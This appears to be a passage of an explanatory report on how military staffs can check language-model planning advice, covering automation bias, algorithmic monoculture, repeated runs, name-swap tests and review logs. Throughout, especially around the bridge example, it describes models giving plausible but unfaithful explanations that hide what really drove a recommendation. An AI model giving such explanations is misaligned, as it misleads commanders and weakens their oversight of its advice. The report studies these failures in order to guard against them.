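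This reply is correct, and a staff that used explanations only to find reasons to reject a plan would lose little by reading them. But in most of the experiments in the table, people given explanations became more willing to accept wrong advice. The reply also applies only when wrong recommendations come with false claims, and the claim about the bridge's supply lines was true.

Another reply, close to Fok and Weld's view, is that a sound argument justifies a plan regardless of what produced it, just as a mathematical proof is valid however its author found the result. But an argument for a plan of attack usually gives a few considerations in its favour and omits many others. The same model could probably write an equally convincing paragraph for the coast road. The commander has to trust that the model weighed the omitted considerations sensibly, and an unfaithful explanation gives a false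 impression of how it did so.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* defends explanations with evidence that, on average, they help to predict a model's behaviour. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% of those from small models, were highly misleading, meaning that every AI model that used them to make predictions got the answer wrong. A 7% rate might be tolerable for supply plans, but it would be harder to accept for a list of 1,000 targets, where about 70 explanations would be highly misleading and nothing would show which ones.

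### Are human staff officers any better?

People misreport their reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave the wrong causes for their own behaviour. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. A model makes a similar mistake if it picks a plan because that plan was listed first, then gives the plan's supply lines as the reason.

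In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), an Air Force officer, applies this to the armed forces. He writes that a company commander may cite terrain and doctrine to explain a manoeuvre that came from intuition, fatigue and fear. He asks why anyone should hold machines to a higher standard.

The fair comparison is between a model's explanations and those of staff officers, who don't always know their own reasons either. No published study appears to have measured whether officers or models more often give the real reasons for a military plan. But even if they did equally badly, a factor missing from a model's explanation could do more damage, because the same model advises many units.

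Suppose 100 brigades each rely on a different officer, and each officer has a 5% chance of giving bad advice for some hidden reason. On average, five brigades get bad advice. If the officers' mistakes are independent, the chance that 20 or more brigades get bad advice is less than one in a million. Now suppose all 100 brigades use one model, which has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that affects this campaign. The average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 brigades get bad advice.

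Real officers attend the same schools and learn the same doctrine, so their mistakes aren't independent. A flawed model also won't give bad advice every time. For both reasons, the difference is smaller than in this example, but probably still large. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call the problem "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that forces using the same AI will be worse at recognising deception and surprise. They don't test this, but it seems likely, because an enemy who discovered what sways the model could use it against every unit.

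Using the same model in every brigade also has an advantage, because a contractor can run the same briefing hundreds of times with one name changed, find the bias and correct it for all of them, which nobody can do with 100 officers. But this helps only if someone runs the test, and a staff that finds the model's explanations convincing has less reason to ask for the test.

A commander can also question a staff officer and hold the officer responsible. Over months, the commander learns each officer's biases, such as being too cautious or underestimating the enemy. Officers know that a bad recommendation may damage their careers, which gives them a reason to check their work and admit doubts. A model can also answer questions, but it faces no consequences if the answer is wrong. Perry accepts that language models carry no moral responsibility and that the commander remains morally responsible.

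### The case against demanding transparency

Perry goes further, arguing that commanders should not expect a model to explain itself during a fight. He thinks stopping to question its reasoning could be fatal because speed matters in battle. In his view, commanders should judge a model as they would a junior officer, by whether it performs consistently, ethically and within acceptable margins of error. He would keep transparency for testing, training and the review afterwards. His example is the inquiry into Operation Eagle Claw, the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, in which investigators looked for a credible trail of decisions rather than what went on in anyone's brain.

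In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that the best advice from advanced AI may be impossible to explain. Their example is General Grant's plan in 1863 to take Vicksburg by marching his army away from its supply lines. General Sherman thought it reckless but obeyed, and the city fell. They expect AI to propose plans that seem just as strange to commanders. They would compare the recommendations of several independently developed AIs instead of asking for reasons. Artillery crews use a similar check, firing only when separate calculations agree.

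Some of this is persuasive. Nobody needs a model to explain each of its trillions of parameters, and an officer with seconds to decide can't examine an argument. Withholding explanations also avoids some delay. In a simulated Taiwan crisis cited by Hill and Blair, leaders slowed down to question an AI's logic. But the delay may have been worthwhile if the advice was bad, and a strike on a fixed building can usually wait.

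The Vicksburg example is weaker than it looks because Sherman knew Grant and had reason to trust him. One famous success is also little evidence of how often a baffling plan is brilliant rather than wrong. A model might recommend a strange route because it detected something the staff missed, or because it is using an old map.

Neither argument defends unfaithful explanations. Perry concedes that no existing language model can reliably show how it reached a decision, and Hill and Blair warn that a made-up rationale creates an "illusion of understanding". If they are right, the software should show a commander in a hurry the recommendation without an explanation. The commander still couldn't tell whether the strange route was inspired or came from an old map, but would at least know that the reasons for it were missing.

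## What can a commander check instead?

A commander can check the evidence behind a recommendation, the tool's past record, and whether the recommendation changes when it shouldn't. None of these checks requires a faithful explanation. But in the brigade example, most of them would miss the influence of the adversary's name, and the one that would probably reveal it needs far more runs than a commander in a hurry is likely to order. Much of the protection therefore has to come from tests done beforehand.

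### Before anyone relies on the tool

Good test results on one kind of task are weak evidence of how a system will perform on another. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) advise commanders to ask how clear a system's scope is, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how its operators will understand its outputs. They point out that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston won't necessarily work in Germany or Russia. They are also wary of chatbots that vendors present as all-purpose assistants, because officers will probably use them for tasks on which nobody has tested them.

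To test faithfulness, a contractor can run the name-swapping test on the unit's own briefings, though it will find only the influences the contractor thinks to look for. Testing ten, including the adversary's name, the order of the plans and the commander's known preferences, would take 2,200 runs per briefing, with 200 for each influence and 200 for the original. This is mostly computer time, but an officer has to confirm that each change shouldn't affect the plan. Ten comparisons at the usual 5% threshold could also produce a false alarm up to 40% of the time, so the contractor should repeat any positive result on a new briefing. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that unnatural edits can make a model refuse or behave oddly, so the altered briefings need to read like real ones.

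Testers can also measure how often the tool is wrong on each kind of task, and the software can show that figure beside the recommendation. For example, it might show that experts rejected 5 of the last 100 supply plans. Probasco and colleagues prefer describing past cases in this way to giving a bare prediction. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems described as more accurate. The West Point cadets also gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested. Because such descriptions affect how much people rely on a system, there is good reason for someone other than the vendor to measure the figure.

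Measuring an error rate takes a lot of time because experts have to grade the plans. If each plan takes half an hour, grading 100 takes 50 hours, and if 5 of them are bad, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate still runs from about 2% to 11%. Two officers should grade some of the same plans, since they may disagree about what counts as a bad one.

A general warning that the tool makes mistakes is easy to give, but the evidence that it works is mixed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. But *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports a hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues in which people who knew that the AI might err checked its recommendations more thoroughly. Stressing that they were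 responsible for the decision had no significant effect. The Pentagon's frequent reminder that humans make the final decisions may therefore do little to make people check more carefully.

All of these tests need repeating when the model changes. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders certify their units' use of such a system frequently, if not continuously. Repeating the tests is slow mainly because experts have to grade the new model's plans. A fixed set of old briefings, each with a list of points that a good plan must cover, would speed up the grading. Until the grading is finished, the screen should label the new model as untested on this task and not display the old model's error rate.

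### Deciding before seeing the advice

An officer can write down a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some participants saw its advice at once, while others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

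| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs clearly reduced over-reliance, but people without any AI still did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also rejected more good advice. Judging from the averages, their accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The designs are worth using if acting on bad advice is much worse than rejecting good advice, as it is for most strikes. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

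Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, and several support deciding before seeing the AI's advice. In one, by Agudo and colleagues, people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. But Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors who made their own diagnosis first sometimes clung to it, or became too trusting of the AI when it agreed with them. Seeing the AI's advice first improved doctors' accuracy, although it also made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

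The review's other findings suggest that getting people to do some checking themselves helps most. Expertise and an understanding of what AI can and can't do also helped. Offering several kinds of explanation did not help people recognise wrong advice, and neither did feedback meant to adjust their trust. Romeo and Conti describe the studies one by one and don't pool the results, so their review can't rank these measures by how well they work.

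Expertise gives only limited protection against an AI's mistakes. In a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% in the most experienced group when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and from 80% to 20% in the least experienced. A commander shouldn't assume that a veteran staff will catch the tool's mistakes.

Training might help if it covers the tool's failures. According to the review, people who saw a system's weaknesses before its strengths made fewer errors but then underestimated it, while people who saw its strengths first relied on it too much. Probasco and colleagues would require operators to qualify through classroom work and practice, with a formal examination for systems involved in lethal decisions.

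Deciding first takes as long as reading the briefing and ranking the plans, perhaps 20 minutes for the brigade, which uses up some of the time the software was supposed to save. Romeo and Conti write that people preferred the simpler designs in the meal experiment, but the difference was small (3.78 against 3.62 on a five-point scale) and not statistically significant.

### Following claims to their sources

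Links let an officer compare a claim with its source document. In Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, links improved participants' judgments, although most participants never clicked on one. Without an explanation, links added only about 11 seconds per question when the answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong.

Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT. People reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT first gave a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people looked at sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

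A planning tool should link each claim to the exact passage and show the document's date. This might have alerted the staff that the map predated the flood. Links don't reveal omissions, which are the most common failing in model-written briefs. Listing the documents that the model retrieved but didn't cite could partly make up for this. A logistics officer could look through a short list in a few minutes.

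### Running the request again

A commander can repeat a request to see how stable the recommendation is. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for advice in a simulated crisis over Taiwan, 20 times per simulation. The recommended actions often had little in common. For most of the models, rewording the request without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than random variation did. The models, which included GPT-4, are long out of date, but the method is still useful.

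Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, turned it into a standard procedure for choices between two options:

1. Ask the same question ten more times.
2. Reword it or reverse the order of the options, in about four versions.
3. Make the situation more specific, in eight versions. For the brigade, one might be a crossing at night.
4. Broaden the situation or move to a related one, in eight versions.

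If the model changes its choice in either of the first two steps, the recommendation counts as unsupported. If it changes its choice in the third step, the advice holds only under some conditions. If it does so in the fourth, nobody should extend the advice to other situations. The procedure takes about 30 extra queries, or about 90 to compare the brigade's three plans in pairs. Its results apply only to the model tested.

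Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 everyday choices with no agreed right answer. For all seven models, people tended to agree more on the choices where the model's recommendation was more stable, and the relationship was statistically significant for six. But people can agree on a bad choice. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) notes that earlier studies found only a weak correlation between consistency and correctness. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, but a model can make the same mistake every time, so agreement is only weak evidence that its recommendation is right.

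### A second officer or a second model

A commander can ask a second officer or a second model to argue for a different plan. The officer may know things that aren't in the briefing, but might need an hour to prepare a serious case, while a model needs perhaps a minute. In the exam experiment, the two-sided explanation did better than the one-sided one.

There is less evidence for having a separate model challenge the first. Okumura suggests having one model propose and another audit, but he tested only a follow-up request to the same model. In Kim and colleagues' interviews, people could ask ChatGPT questions such as why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, although all three changes corrected a wrong answer.

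A persuasive challenger could also talk a commander out of a good plan. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.5 argued against answers that people had been unsure about. It persuaded them 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. The challenger should therefore supply facts that the staff can look up. It preferably shouldn't see the first model's explanation, or it may concentrate on disputing the reasons given there, such as supply lines. A challenger from another company may have different faults, but all seven models in Jensen and colleagues' study showed some bias by country.

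Agudo and colleagues would reverse the roles, with a person making the decision and the AI pointing out possible errors.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find out what drove an output by examining the computation inside the model. In the brigade's case, a researcher could look for internal activity that represents the adversary's country, suppress it, and see whether the ranking changes. In principle, this is better evidence than anything the model writes about itself.

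A staff can't yet use this as a check in practice. Herrewijnen and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that these methods are so complex that only people with advanced expertise can use them. Older tools that score the influence of each word need too much computing power for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Researchers also need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't normally give to customers.

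A language model could translate the technical findings into plain English for officers. Herrewijnen and colleagues see promise in this, but warn that the model may overinterpret the findings, leave things out or invent causes. The commander would then have another model-written explanation that might be wrong. For now, interpretability is probably most useful to a developer's own specialists, who could use it to suggest which details a contractor should vary in its tests.

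### Three checks on the bridge

Suppose again that the coast road is the better plan, but the tool recommends the bridge, partly because of the adversary's name.

An operations officer who ranks the plans first might choose the coast road. The disagreement gives the staff a reason to look harder, and the commander knows that a qualified person preferred another plan. But the officer may change their mind after reading the true claim about supply lines. If the officer had also preferred the bridge, the match with the tool's choice would have made the staff more confident in the wrong plan, and nobody learns about the name in either case.

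Checking the sources does worse, because it would only confirm that the bridge has the shortest supply lines.

Running the request again is more revealing. In the invented test, the tool ranked the bridge first in 70% of runs with the original briefing. The chance that at least one of ten repeats puts another plan first is:

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

The staff would almost certainly discover that the recommendation is unstable, but they would need to change the name to find out why. With another name, the bridge came first in only 50% of runs, so a single run with the new name would produce a different first choice half the time. However, 30% of runs with the old name would also produce a different first choice. If the staff initially saw a 30% chance that the name mattered this much, seeing the first choice change once would raise that to only about 42%. They would need about 93 runs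 of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Of the three checks, only the name swap would have exposed the hidden factor, and only if someone had thought to test the name. A changed choice after the swap might not count as a fault under Vardi and Sedoc's procedure, because a different adversary could be treated as a related situation. In a related situation, a changed choice only limits how far the advice extends. The staff therefore has to decide beforehand that the adversary's name shouldn't matter when its forces are described in full.

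### Comparing the advice with what happened

People are poor at telling a reliable AI adviser from an unreliable one through conversation alone. Jones and colleagues had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with a chatbot that argued either for right answers or for wrong ones. When people weren't told the correct answers, the reliable adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%.

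Even with immediate feedback, students in the first experiment who had just seen the adviser get four questions wrong still let it change their minds on a fifth question in 61% of cases. They had been unsure of their own answer to that question, as commanders often are when they ask for advice.

Feedback in war is slower and less reliable. Nobody finds out how a rejected plan would have gone, and a bad plan can succeed because the enemy blunders. Reviewers can still check narrower facts, such as whether the fuel arrived on time or whether the tool identified a building correctly. They should sample rejected recommendations as well as accepted ones. If each takes 15 minutes, reviewing 20 a week would take one officer five hours.

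Such a review needs a log of the inputs, the model version and the output, so that reviewers can attribute each error to the right model. The reviews would also keep the error rates on the screen up to date. Probasco and colleagues recommend routine logging and want units to share performance data with analysts. They also propose giving each unit an AI safety officer to record incidents, much as existing safety officers report mishaps, and making some of the reports public. These proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't test whether they reduce errors.

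### When there are only minutes to decide

Fifty teams handling 5,000 targets a day would have 14 minutes per target, which is enough for several checks. The officer can look at the evidence and write a provisional judgment, then open the linked record and check its date. Meanwhile, the software can repeat the request ten times in parallel and reverse the order of the options, then show how many runs agreed. A study by Cao and colleagues, included in Romeo and Conti's review, found that having less time for the final decision increased the influence of the AI's suggestion, while having more time to look beforehand encouraged people to trust their own judgment. Officers short of time should therefore spend more of it on the evidence before they see the recommendation.

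At 45 seconds per target, the officer can do little more than read what the software has already prepared, such as the error rate for this kind of target, the age of the record and the number of runs that agreed. A commander can make this information more useful by setting rules in advance, such as forbidding approval of a strike if the runs disagree or the record is more than a month old. Probasco and colleagues recommend setting criteria for when a unit may use a system and changing them as conditions change, as commanders already do with rules of engagement.

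Faithfulness tests, error-rate measurement, operator training and retesting of a new model all have to be done before the operation, as does most of a second officer's work. If nobody has tested the current model on the kind of target in question, the commander should slow down approvals or not use the model's rankings for urgent strikes.
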